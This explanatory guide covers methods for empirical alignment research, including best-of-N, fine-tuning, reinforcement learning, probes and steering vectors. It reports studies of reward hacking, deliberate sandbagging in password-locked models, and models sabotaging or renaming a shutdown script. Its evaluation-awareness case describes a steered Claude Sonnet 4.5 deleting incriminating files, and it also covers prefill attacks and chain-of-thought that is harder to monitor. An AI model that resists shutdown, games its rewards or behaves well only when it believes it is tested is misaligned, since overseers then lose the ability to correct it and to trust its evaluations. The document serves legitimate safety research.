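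If best-of-N works, the model can already produce the desired output at least occasionally, and the scorer can find it. If it fails, the model may never have produced a good answer, or the scorer may have missed one. Reading some of the rejected answers helps to tell which happened.

#### How it exposes a faulty reward

Before writing any training code, a researcher can sample a large batch of answers and read the highest-scoring ones as examples of what reinforcement learning would make common. Best-of-N sampling also favours answers that score highly, but it doesn't make the model write them more often. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With this penalty, ideal training would multiply the probability of each answer by e^(λ × score) and rescale the results to add up to 1, where a larger λ means a weaker penalty.

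In the running example, the scorer might be a second model that rates how well each question tests for agreement with a mistaken user. If the ten highest-rated questions out of 1,000 all show a user pleading at length, the scorer probably gives higher ratings to emotional language. The researcher can correct the scorer's prompt and rescore the same questions. Without this check, the researcher might discover the fault only after a training run.

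Wahi worked through an example with five possible answers in which the scorer overrates the two rarest. In this example, a single answer has an average true quality of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The answer the scorer rates highest out of 8 averages 0.68, but the highest-rated out of 100 averages only 0.29, because 100 answers nearly always include an overrated one. Under an idealised version of reinforcement learning, average quality similarly rises to 0.67, then falls to 0.40 at the strongest setting.

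The same rise and fall occurs with real models, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes it as a common trend. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which the preference labels had 25 per cent noise, about the rate at which human raters disagree. Results got worse once N exceeded 16. Perez's recommendation of 100 samples is therefore good advice only if the scorer is reliable. Researchers who are unsure of their scorer can label a few of the winning answers by hand at N = 8 and N = 100 and compare the two sets.

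#### What the preview misses

Best-of-N can only return answers that the model writes, and a small batch may miss rare ones, so a batch with no reward hacking does not show that a reward is safe to train on. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments in which a small model wrote stories about an ancient forest and received a hidden reward for using an arbitrary word. The word "Tuesday" appeared in 0.16 per cent of the stories before training and in 47.7 per cent at step 100. At the initial rate, only about 15 per cent of batches of 100 stories would contain the word, and a batch would need almost 1,900 stories to have a 95 per cent chance of containing it.

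How often a model shows a fault before training is also an unreliable guide to how soon the fault will dominate its answers during training. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 reinforcement-learning runs on coding tasks with known loopholes and measured when at least half of a model's answers exploited one. Models that cheated more before training did not always reach this point sooner. With the same starting model, the timing also depended on the learning rate, the order of the tasks and the number of answers per task. Models can also respond differently to a flawed reward. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), cheating by two Qwen models rose from almost nothing to a peak of 80 to 90 per cent, while a Llama model of similar size hardly cheated.

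Best-of-N can thus reveal a bad reward, but a reward that passes this test may still be bad. Skipping it is reasonable when each attempt takes a lot of compute or time, or when good demonstrations are available and nobody has a usable scorer.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Fine-tuning becomes worthwhile when a researcher has good examples but no prompt that produces similar output reliably or cheaply enough. In the running example, the training data could be 300 questions that passed best-of-N sampling and a human check. Fine-tuning may not be worthwhile for a one-off set of 500 questions. If 5 per cent of the prompted model's questions are good, generating the 10,000 or so needed may still take less effort than training and testing a fine-tuned model.

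Perez considers three settings most important: the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), the batch size (the number of examples per update) and the number of epochs (passes through the data). He recommended starting with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which sets sensible defaults, and switching to open models only if necessary.

For example, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b, an open model, to study how models learn to exploit faulty tests of their code. It used a learning rate of 0.00001. With a batch size of 4, one epoch of 611 problems took about 153 updates. The group evaluated only versions of the model from the first two epochs. It found two exploits in about 10,000 attempts at the start, but the rate later reached 61 per cent. EleutherAI chose fine-tuning over reinforcement learning because fine-tuning allowed many more experiments and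 gave a more predictable learning curve. Its reinforcement-learning software had also caused persistent problems. The group said its method for predicting exploits still needed testing in real reinforcement-learning runs.

#### Checking that the model has learned anything

Perez recommends checking that the loss on test examples is lower than chance. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model to label evaluation questions as usable or unusable. The loss for one question is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. A model that always gives each label a probability of 50 per cent has a loss of −ln(0.5), or 0.693. If the test loss stays above this, the researcher should look for a fault in the data or the settings before giving up on the idea.

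For four equally likely answers, the value is 1.386. It is lower when some answers are more common than others. If 90 per cent of the questions are usable, a model can reach 0.325 without reading the questions, by always giving "usable" a probability of 90 per cent.

Perez also advises looking at both loss and accuracy, since one can improve while the other gets worse. Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 60 per cent on nine questions out of ten, and 0.1 per cent on the tenth. Its accuracy is 90 per cent, but its average loss is 1.15, well above that of random guessing, because the loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. Accuracy is the relevant measure for picking the more likely label, but a model whose probabilities are used to rank many candidates should not be confidently wrong.

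A successful run shows that the model can learn the behaviour from these examples, though the behaviour may not carry over to different ones. A failed run may be due to poor settings, too few examples or an unsuitable model. According to EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, the group found it harder than expected to get models to cheat through reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning experiments then showed that GPT-OSS models carried cheating over to new coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models, so the group switched to GPT-OSS.

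### Reinforcement learning as a last resort

Perez puts reinforcement learning last because its experiments take longer, use more computing power and need more complicated code. It is most useful when nobody can supply good examples but a program can recognise success.

In the running example, this would be the case if the researcher wanted questions that lead a particular model to agree with mistaken users. Few people could write these reliably, but checking whether the model agreed is easy. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) deals with a similar problem, training an "investigator" to write prompts that make a target model produce a given response. The researchers first recorded the target's responses to ordinary prompts. They then fine-tuned the investigator to predict the prompt from the response, which required no handwritten examples. Fine-tuning alone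 did not elicit the desired responses reliably enough, so they added several stages of reinforcement learning.

A simpler method in between is to sample many answers, fine-tune the model on the best ones and repeat. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) used a version called expert iteration in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. In each round, the model attempted 640 problems and they fine-tuned it on the best 64 solutions. A researcher who already has a scorer and working fine-tuning code can try this with little extra programming.

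Both methods can fail because the model never produces anything worth rewarding, but it might still be able to learn the task from demonstrations. If the score rises, the researcher still needs a separate test, because the model may have learned to exploit the scorer.

### When prompting understates what training can achieve

Greenblatt and colleagues studied whether training can reveal abilities that prompting does not. They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, so testing them without the password would underestimate them. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Reinforcement learning also recovered most of the coding performance, but it did worse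 on mathematics because, without the password, the model rarely found a correct solution to reinforce.

These models may be easier to unlock than ones that hide an ability for other reasons. When the team trained small models with the password from the start, instead of adding it afterwards, unlocking them took two to four times as much data. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that deliberately underperform, also reports good results from training but gives a similar warning. Even so, a researcher who wants to rule out a dangerous ability should not rely on prompting alone.

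Training can also help a model find outputs it would otherwise almost never write. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) compares reinforcement learning, best-of-N and repeated prompting as ways to search for loopholes, giving each method the same number of attempts. Only reinforcement learning found a large share of the loopholes while keeping false alarms low. The other two methods stayed close to what the original model wrote.

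*YIELD* (2026) tests models on asking interview questions, a task closer to the running example. Its main measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the questions that human interviewers asked. On academic interviews, Llama 3.1 8B scored 46.9 with a prompt and 12.5 after a form of reinforcement learning that uses recorded conversations. Prompted models also used 540 tokens, compared with 180 for trained models. But training on interviews teaches a model their style, so the lower perplexity does not show that the prompted model's questions were worse at getting information.

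On other tasks, a better prompt can beat training. Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, using the model Qwen3 8B. GRPO had 24,000 attempts at each task.

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
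| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA did best where the model needed a good procedure and could follow one once it was written down. For HotpotQA, the new prompt included an instruction to use the second search to look for what the first had missed. Reinforcement learning did better on competition mathematics, perhaps because that skill is harder to put into instructions. However, AIME-2025 has only 30 problems, and the gap amounts to about two of them. Agrawal and colleagues mention that recent GRPO projects used up to hundreds of thousands of attempts, so longer training might have changed the ranking.

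Wahi suggests separating three possible reasons for such differences: what a method can express, how efficiently it searches and how much information its feedback contains. GEPA used error messages and reasoning as feedback, while GRPO used only a score, so GEPA's advantage may come partly from richer feedback. A fair test of whether a project needs training should compare training with a prompt that someone has seriously tried to improve, not with a first draft.

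### Reasoning models and agents

Perez published his sequence before models that reason at length and agents that work for hours became common. The chat window is still a good place to start, but some of the later steps don't suit these systems as well.

Worked examples are less practical for agents, because one example may be a long record of commands and results. Agrawal and colleagues note that even a single example can be too long for a complex task. They say instructions alone succeed partly because models have become better at following them. For an agent, it is therefore usually better to read a few failed runs and improve the instructions before collecting examples.

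Best-of-N also takes a lot of agent time when each attempt is long. If one attempt takes an hour, a batch of 100 uses 100 hours of agent time, even if the attempts run in parallel. The scorer may also have to judge the whole record as well as the final answer. Testing the reward on a short part of the task takes less time, but it will miss loopholes that appear only later in a run.

A good fixed prompt is still a strong baseline for agents. *A Control System, a Dataset, and a Recipe* (2026) compares one with two methods that keep learning from results without changing the model's weights. Across two models and three kinds of task, the fixed prompt beat both methods in four of the six combinations. On tool-use tasks, one model succeeded 96 per cent of the time with the fixed prompt and at most 62 per cent with the other methods, but the smaller model did better with continued learning, at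 68 per cent compared with 56 per cent for the fixed prompt.

Reinforcement learning is no longer always slow or expensive. Prime Intellect ran a 100-step experiment on a one-billion-weight model in 30 minutes for $0.64. For questions about how reinforcement learning itself changes a model, a small run like this may be the quickest informative test and is worth doing before spending days on prompts. Small runs can also help plan larger ones. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-weight model and used it to predict when cheating would take over in a 4-billion-weight model. The typical error was 11 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for an estimate from five real runs of the larger model.

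This worked for models of the same family on the same set of coding problems, and other findings may not transfer as well. In one of Prime Intellect's experiments, the prompt told the model that it could optimise for any scoring pattern. With this instruction, the one-billion-parameter model learned to exploit the hidden reward by step 51, sooner than without the instruction, but a three-billion-parameter model did not learn to exploit it within 100 steps.

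## Trying simple methods first on a model's internals

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gives advice similar to Perez's for work on a model's internals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* tells researchers to spend a few days on prompting, steering vectors and linear probes before trying anything more complex. The team's list of first methods also includes prefill attacks and reading the chain of thought. In a prefill attack, a researcher writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue.

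The team calls this approach method minimalism. It had noticed that interpretability researchers, including its own members, were strongly biased towards exciting or intellectually satisfying techniques, and thought this often led to poor decisions. Disappointing results from sparse autoencoders, which the team had studied for much of 2024, partly motivated the approach. Each component added to a method also brings another setting to tune, more code and more places for bugs. These problems are worst on the largest models, where every experiment is slow and expensive.

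Which methods count as simple depends on the tools researchers already have. Cross-layer transcoders, for example, are networks that stand in for parts of a model so that researchers can trace which features influence which. Training them is a substantial project, but the team thinks that people who already have them, and can easily map these influences, should treat them as a standard tool. The team would also welcome a highly complex method that verifiably did better on an important task, and asks only that researchers try the standard methods first.

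Simple methods are worth trying first even when someone chose a problem because only one special technique seemed likely to solve it, since that belief may be wrong. If they fail, the project loses only a few days out of several months. They have to be tried carefully, though, because a badly written prompt or a carelessly trained probe can make an elaborate method look necessary when it isn't.

### Explaining shutdown resistance from the outside

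In the team's own example, the investigation ended before anyone looked at the model's activations. Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, had reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. OpenAI's o3 did this frequently and Gemini 2.5 Pro less often. The models might have been trying to preserve themselves, or the explanation might have been more ordinary. Methods that use a model's internals were expensive to run on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the team started by reading its reasoning.

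Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes the experiment. The model works at a command line and fetches maths problems one at a time by running a command called next_task. It has to continue until the word "Done" appears and then submit all its answers. The third time it runs the command, it also receives a notice that the next call will shut the machine down. A model that complies therefore cannot submit any answers.

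The team counted an episode as compliant only if the model's very next action was to run next_task again. Looking around the file system first counted as a failure. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage, so its percentages are not comparable with these, each of which comes from 1,000 episodes with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| What the team told the model | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
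| Warning that a shutdown may come and that it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown only after it submits its answers | 100% |

With the original instructions, the model often tried to submit early, save its results or read the shutdown script. With the warning, it sometimes tried to rename the script or remove the permission to run it. Whenever it disobeyed the warning, it mentioned in its reasoning a need to complete the main task, or at least to keep its progress. This suggested that the model had received two conflicting instructions and could not tell which took priority.

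The team tested this explanation by stating the priority in the prompt, and the resistance disappeared. The threat of replacement did not bring it back, although that threat should have provoked a survival drive if the model had one. The same wording also worked on o3 and o4-mini, in 500 episodes each. In the last condition, the team removed the conflict without changing the instructions, and all three models complied every time.

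A model's written reasoning is weak evidence on its own, because it may not reflect what led to the model's action. The hypothesis came from this reasoning, and the changes to the prompt and the environment tested it. The last condition is especially useful because it doesn't rely on a stronger instruction to obey.

However, the clarified prompt also told the model to keep calling next_task, because the model had sometimes made no call at all, believing this was how to accept a shutdown. Some of the remaining 16 per cent were therefore misunderstandings about how to comply, but the experiment does not show how many. Even 1,000 successes out of 1,000 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. The team acknowledged that resistance might reappear with more samples or in a modified environment.

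Google DeepMind's study explains what Gemini 2.5 Pro did in one environment much better than it explains shutdown resistance in general. In Palisade's follow-up, clearer prompts did not completely eliminate resistance. Google DeepMind tried those prompts in its own environment and found them less effective than its own wording. Palisade then found that some Codex models, which OpenAI specialises for coding, still resisted occasionally even with clarified instructions. Palisade could not examine these closed models, but guessed that coding models may be inclined to look for puzzles and that a script they can disable resembles one.

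One commenter disputed the explanation even for that environment, arguing that a model might work out that avoiding shutdown helps it with its goal but give this less weight than an explicit order. Adding an order would then stop the behaviour without showing that the reasoning was absent, and developers cannot write an order for every such case. A member of the team replied that the model needed only to reason that shutdown would prevent this particular task, and that the case no longer provided evidence of a general drive to survive. The two sides largely agree about what the model did but disagree about whether such narrow reasoning is already the worrying kind, and more prompts of this sort could not settle that disagreement.

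### Linear probes

A model's output doesn't always show what a researcher wants to know. For example, the researcher with 500 questions in which a user holds a mistaken belief can see when the model agrees with the user, but not whether it missed the mistake or detected it and agreed anyway. A linear probe can give some evidence about which happened.

For each question, the researcher first writes a second version in which the user's belief is correct. They run the model on all 1,000 prompts and save its activations at one layer, either for the last token or averaged over the prompt. Each prompt then has a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, x, and a label, "mistaken" or "correct".

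The usual probe is logistic regression. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and turns the total into a probability that the user is mistaken:

z = w·x + b, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A total of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, and a total of 2 gives 88 per cent. Training finds the weights w and the constant b that minimise the same loss as in the fine-tuning example, usually with a penalty for large weights. It normally takes seconds or minutes on an ordinary computer.

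A difference of class means is simpler still. The researcher averages the activations of each class and subtracts one average from the other to get w. A new prompt counts as "mistaken" if its activations fall on the "mistaken" side of the midpoint between the averages, measured along w. The method needs no training, but it can give too much weight to noisy numbers. Suppose one number averages 3 for mistaken users and 1 for correct ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each class. A second number averages 10 and 6, with a standard deviation of 20. If both are independent and normally distributed, the difference of means gives the second number twice the weight of the first and is right only 55 per cent of the time. Logistic regression would rely almost entirely on the first and be right about 98 per cent of the time. Dividing each number by its overall standard deviation first raises the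 simpler method's accuracy to over 97 per cent.

#### Controls for a probe

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a careful version. Most of its classifiers use features from sparse autoencoders, but the same precautions apply to ordinary activations. For four text-classification tasks, the researchers took up to 2,000 training examples and 500 test examples per class. They removed duplicates, including any test text that also appeared in the training data. They chose the strength of the penalty by five-fold cross-validation, which means training on four-fifths of the data, checking on the remaining fifth and rotating. They selected and scaled the features again within each rotation, so the held-back fifth could not influence either step.

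The researchers also ran some probes on deliberately limited inputs, such as 20 randomly chosen features or only the direction in which activations vary most. If a probe on such inputs does almost as well as the main one, the main result is weak evidence about the features of interest.

In the running example, both versions of a question should go in the training set or both in the test set. Otherwise, the probe will be tested on near-copies of its training data. A second test set should come from another source, such as questions written by people. The model that generated the first set may have phrased mistaken beliefs more confidently, and a probe could detect the confidence instead of the mistake. If accuracy is 95 per cent on new questions from the same generator and 60 per cent on questions written by people, the probe has mostly learned patterns specific to the generator's questions.

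Shuffling the labels tests for a different problem, which is accuracy that arises by chance. With 800 training examples and several thousand numbers per example, a linear classifier can almost always fit any set of labels perfectly, including random ones, so accuracy on the training data is meaningless. The researcher should assign the labels at random and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. Test accuracy should then be close to 50 per cent. If the researcher tested 40 layers on 100 prompts each and reported only the best result, that result would be about 61 per cent by chance alone if the layers gave independent results. Shuffling cannot reveal that the probe relies on confident wording, because it also breaks the link between the labels and the wording, so the researcher still needs the second source to test for that.

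It is also worth training a classifier on the words of the prompt, and asking the model directly whether the user is mistaken. If either does as well as the probe, using the activations has not improved detection.

A probe that passes all these tests shows only that the information is present in the activations. The model may not use it when choosing an answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) draws this distinction. Probes also depend on the examples that researchers can label. Google DeepMind describes a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark of such admissions but fail on a model that deceives strategically.

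### Steering vectors

To find out whether a direction in the activations affects behaviour, a researcher can change the activations and see what the model does. Steering replaces the activations h at a chosen layer with

h + αv,

where v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the property that v represents. A program usually makes this change at every token while the model reads the prompt and writes its answer.

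The simplest way to get v is from a contrastive pair, two prompts that differ only in the property of interest. The researcher runs the model on both and subtracts one prompt's last-token activations from the other's. One pair can be enough, while a probe usually needs many labelled examples. Averaging over many pairs makes v depend less on the wording of any one pair. The difference of class means from the 1,000 prompts is already such an average, so it can serve as both a probe and a steering vector.

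The right strength depends on the size of the activations. If they have a typical length of 100 and v has a length of 5, an α of 2 adds a change one-tenth as long as the activations. A change that is too small has no visible effect, and one that is too large makes the model produce nonsense. Researchers normally have to try several values of α, preferably on prompts they will not use in the final test.

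The most important control is to steer with several random vectors of the same length. If these change the behaviour just as much, the effect probably comes from disturbing the model and not from the property being studied. A researcher should also check for side effects on cases that should not change. Suppose steering against agreement raises accuracy from 40 to 70 per cent when users are wrong, but lowers it from 95 to 65 per cent when they are right. Average accuracy across the two groups stays at 67.5 per cent. The model disagrees more often but is no better at telling who is right. A test on mistaken users alone would have missed this.

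Testing random vectors cannot rule out that v also represents a property other than the intended one. In the running example, a vector meant to represent agreement might also represent politeness. This is the main uncertainty in the best-known recent use of steering in a safety test.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested it in 100 invented scenarios that gave it an opportunity to misbehave, such as by deleting incriminating files when nobody was keeping logs. The model did nothing misaligned in any of them. In over 80 per cent, though, it also wrote that the situation looked like a test, so it might behave well only when tested. Making the scenarios more realistic would have been difficult, because Google DeepMind points out that the model can recognise text written by language models, which rules out most easy ways of making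 them.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, researchers used 14 vectors to try to suppress the model's awareness of being tested. Four came from contrastive pairs, for example by subtracting the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario". The other ten were sparse-autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The researchers steered against each vector at every token. They tuned the strength by hand to get the largest effect without seriously degrading the model, and excluded answers that a classifier marked as garbled.

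Every vector made the model mention testing less often. Some also led to misaligned actions, in 8 to 9 per cent of scenarios at most, but most vectors led to them in 1 to 5 per cent of scenarios or in none. In one steered scenario, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files that would have exposed it. Steering with ten random sparse-autoencoder features reduced mentions of testing by less and produced no misaligned actions.

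The exact figure of about 8 per cent deserves little weight. Eight cases out of 100 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 4 to 15 per cent, and picking the highest of 14 results tends to exaggerate the effect. The comparison with random features is better evidence that the choice of vector mattered. This comparison is less exact for the contrastive pairs, because the random features matched the length of the other features, while the pair vectors varied in length.

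The effect also depended heavily on the kind of test:

| Test | Mentioned being tested, without steering | Misaligned, without steering | Misaligned, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities to misbehave (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

#### What else could explain the rise

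The vectors might have combined awareness of being tested with a tendency to behave well. Subtracting such a vector would directly make the model behave worse, even if the model would never have misbehaved outside a test. Anthropic could not rule this out but thought it unlikely, because the contrastive prompts mention nothing good or bad and the features did not appear to represent ethics. Google DeepMind's team also raised this possibility and doubted that it explained the result.

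Steering may also have harmed the model's thinking in a more specific way. When Sonnet 4.5 deleted the files, it did not reason about the deletion first, which was unusual for misaligned behaviour in these scenarios. Anthropic suggested that steering might have put the model into a mode of taking every available action without considering the ethics, or slightly weakened its reasoning. Random features provide some evidence against general damage, but not against damage specific to these vectors.

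Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did this work, told Google DeepMind that several vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading it to commit blackmail. Fewer mentions of testing were therefore not a sufficient sign of success either. A researcher who had tried only one of those vectors might have concluded that awareness of testing made no difference. Since a contrastive pair takes minutes to write, it makes sense to try several before concluding that awareness does or doesn't matter.

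Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. But even with the most effective steering, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which took misaligned actions in about 11 per cent of the first set of scenarios and over 40 per cent of the sabotage ones. Steering had a stronger effect on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, in some cases raising its rate of misaligned actions above Sonnet 4's. The later training therefore probably improved the model's behaviour as well as its ability to spot a test.

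In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda credited the result to "incredibly stupid methods", and his team considers a vector from a single contrastive pair the best of those that Anthropic tried. The system card supports a slightly weaker claim, because at least two vectors increased several kinds of concerning behaviour in longer, automated audits. One came from the pair about fictional and real scenarios, and the other was the "fake or suspicious content" feature. Anthropic found that feature by searching for features that became more active on such tests during training, so nobody had to guess the concept in advance. The simple method did about as well with far less preparation, but Anthropic already had the sparse autoencoders, so their features were just as easy to try.

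### When a claim needs a baseline

The shutdown study didn't need to test whether a probe would have found the explanation faster. Google DeepMind explains why by distinguishing contributions to understanding, such as this study, from contributions to methodology. Researchers who claim that a method is a good way to solve a problem have to compare it with other methods. For example, a new tool that uncovers a model's hidden goal in 70 per cent of cases is no advance if a prefill attack does so in 80 per cent. The example is invented, but the team did find that prefill attacks were the best available way to get models to reveal secret knowledge.

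The team asks that a claim about how a model works be backed by a prediction that could have turned out wrong. For example, an earlier paper from its members claimed that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses a request. If so, removing that direction should make the model answer harmful requests. The result of that test doesn't depend on how efficiently the researchers found the direction.

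Many projects make both kinds of claim. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, whom the team supervised, compared a model trained to reason at length with its base model. The two models' predictions differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The base model could continue reasonably well from "Wait" but was bad at writing it at the right points. Venhoff and Arcuschin then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the answer and the reasoning model only signalled when to go back. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

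The team saw little need to compare their way of measuring differences with other ways, because they had used it only to arrive at the idea. They still wanted baselines for the hybrid's score. The obvious one is the base model's own score. A version that goes back at random moments would also be useful, because it would show whether the timing matters or whether any second look helps.

Baselines are needed more often than this distinction might suggest. The team thinks that most of interpretability's contributions to safety are about methods, because today's models differ from the future systems it worries about. It applies this view to its own work, including a project in which two other researchers it supervised used sparse autoencoders to find features that indicate whether a model knows facts about a person or thing. The team valued the project more as evidence that sparse autoencoders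 are good for exploration than for what it revealed about models making things up. A reader who values it for the same reason needs to know whether a simpler way of exploring would have found those features too.

### Probes and more complex tools in 2026

Comparisons between simple and complex tools depend on how carefully researchers set up the simple one. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, discusses two studies that appear to disagree. One found that classifiers using sparse-autoencoder features did better than probes, which here are classifiers using a model's ordinary activations, when the probes used only the last token. In the other, the probes learned which tokens to weight most, and the advantage of the sparse-autoencoder features shrank. The survey warns that other differences between the studies may also have contributed. Still, researchers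 who claim to beat a probe should let it use the whole text, not just the last token.

Simple methods do not always work best. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines at steering. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes and sparse autoencoders both fail when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. For instance, a probe trained on mistaken beliefs about geography and on polite disagreement may not recognise a politely expressed mistake about geography. Test data should therefore include combinations that are missing from the training data.

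Single neurons need even less preparation than a probe. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons from open models to detect harmful text and to steer outputs. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, with a strength that depends on the context, so it acts like a built-in steering vector. They chose each neuron by looking at the passages that activated it most and at its effect on the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they were about as good as trained methods. This makes them a reasonable first attempt when no labels are available, and a baseline for tools that require training.

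Probes are also practical for developers, because they add little computation to a model that is already running. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking, and that probes can detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. For rare behaviour, the rate of false alarms matters more than accuracy. Suppose a model cheats in one run out of 1,000, and a probe catches 95 per cent of the cheating but also flags 1 per cent of honest runs. Only about 9 per cent of its alarms would be real. Such a probe is useful for choosing which runs to examine more closely, but an alarm alone is not enough to conclude that a model cheated.

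#### Turning activations into text

The strongest recent case for a complex tool is Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained two copies of a language model as a pair. One turns the target model's activations into a written description, and the other is trained to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations.

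AI agents with this tool outperformed the baselines on a benchmark that requires finding out what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and they could succeed even without access to that model's training data. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool also revealed cases in which the model believed it was in a test but did not say so. The descriptions can reveal things that nobody was looking for, while a researcher has to think of such a belief before using a probe or a contrastive pair to look for it.

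However, the training does not reward the descriptions for being faithful, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods, including changes to the prompt. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) disputes that such descriptions explain why a model behaved as it did. Like Gemini's reasoning in the shutdown study, a description is best used as a source of hypotheses to test. Training the two extra models would be far too much work for a first attempt, but Anthropic has released trained versions for several popular open models, so the tool is now quick enough to try early on those models.

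Anthropic's interpretability team has moved closer to Google DeepMind's position. Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but over the previous year had shifted towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

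One of Lindsey's reasons for the change weakens the recommendation to read the chain of thought, which both teams have relied on. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading the chain of thought is still the quickest way to get a first hypothesis, but if it doesn't mention a motive, that is now weaker evidence that the model lacks one. Someone repeating the shutdown study on one of these models should rely more on changes to the prompt and the environment, and add a probe or a steering vector sooner than the team had to with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

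## Shortening the time from idea to result

A researcher learns little from even the simplest method if each result takes days to arrive. Most experiments on an unfamiliar question run in sequence, because the researcher uses each result to decide what to try next. Suppose it takes ten such experiments to find out why a model agrees with mistaken users. The work takes a month at three days per experiment, ten days at one day, and five hours at half an hour.

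More computers help only with experiments that don't depend on one another. A researcher can test ten learning rates at once, but if each experiment depends on the result of the last, the only way to run them all at once is to include the follow-ups to every possible result. If each experiment has two possible results that call for different follow-ups, a chain of three takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 experiments, and a chain of ten takes 1,023. The researcher would also have to know all the possible results in advance, and Nanda thinks that early in a project the right explanation is usually one that nobody has thought of yet.

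### The overnight cycle

In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez recommends keeping frequent runs to about 16 hours at most, so that they fit around the working day. A researcher can start a run at six in the evening, read the results at ten the next morning, decide what to do next, write the code and start the next run that evening. Perez thinks longer runs are almost never worth the slower feedback.

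Slightly longer runs can delay research by more than the added run time. Suppose a researcher works from ten to six and needs a full day to study each result and prepare the next run. With 16-hour runs, they complete one cycle a day. A 20-hour run started at six finishes at two the next afternoon, so half of the work has to wait until the following day, and the next run starts at two that afternoon. Two cycles then take three days instead of two, although each run is only a quarter longer.

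Perez also wants experiments running almost all the time. If they take eight hours or more, something should be running at least half the time. While waiting, the researcher can prepare the next experiment or start others in parallel. Perez considers it a sign of success when a weekly meeting of 30 or even 60 minutes is too short to discuss all the results.

That sign measures the number of results, not how much anyone learned from them. Hughes and Perez help correct for this by listing questions to ask before starting an experiment. What result does the researcher expect, and would it be useful to know? Are one model and one dataset enough for now? Is the experiment changing too many things at once? If the answers are unfavorable, having a machine free overnight is not a good enough reason to run the experiment.

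#### Ways to shorten a run

The time it takes to test a model on a set of questions is roughly

(number of questions × tokens per answer) / tokens generated per second.

Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, each answer takes 1,000 tokens, and the system generates 500 tokens per second across all its parallel requests. The test takes over five and a half hours. With 1,000 questions and 300 tokens per answer, it takes 10 minutes, and a model five times as fast would finish in two minutes.

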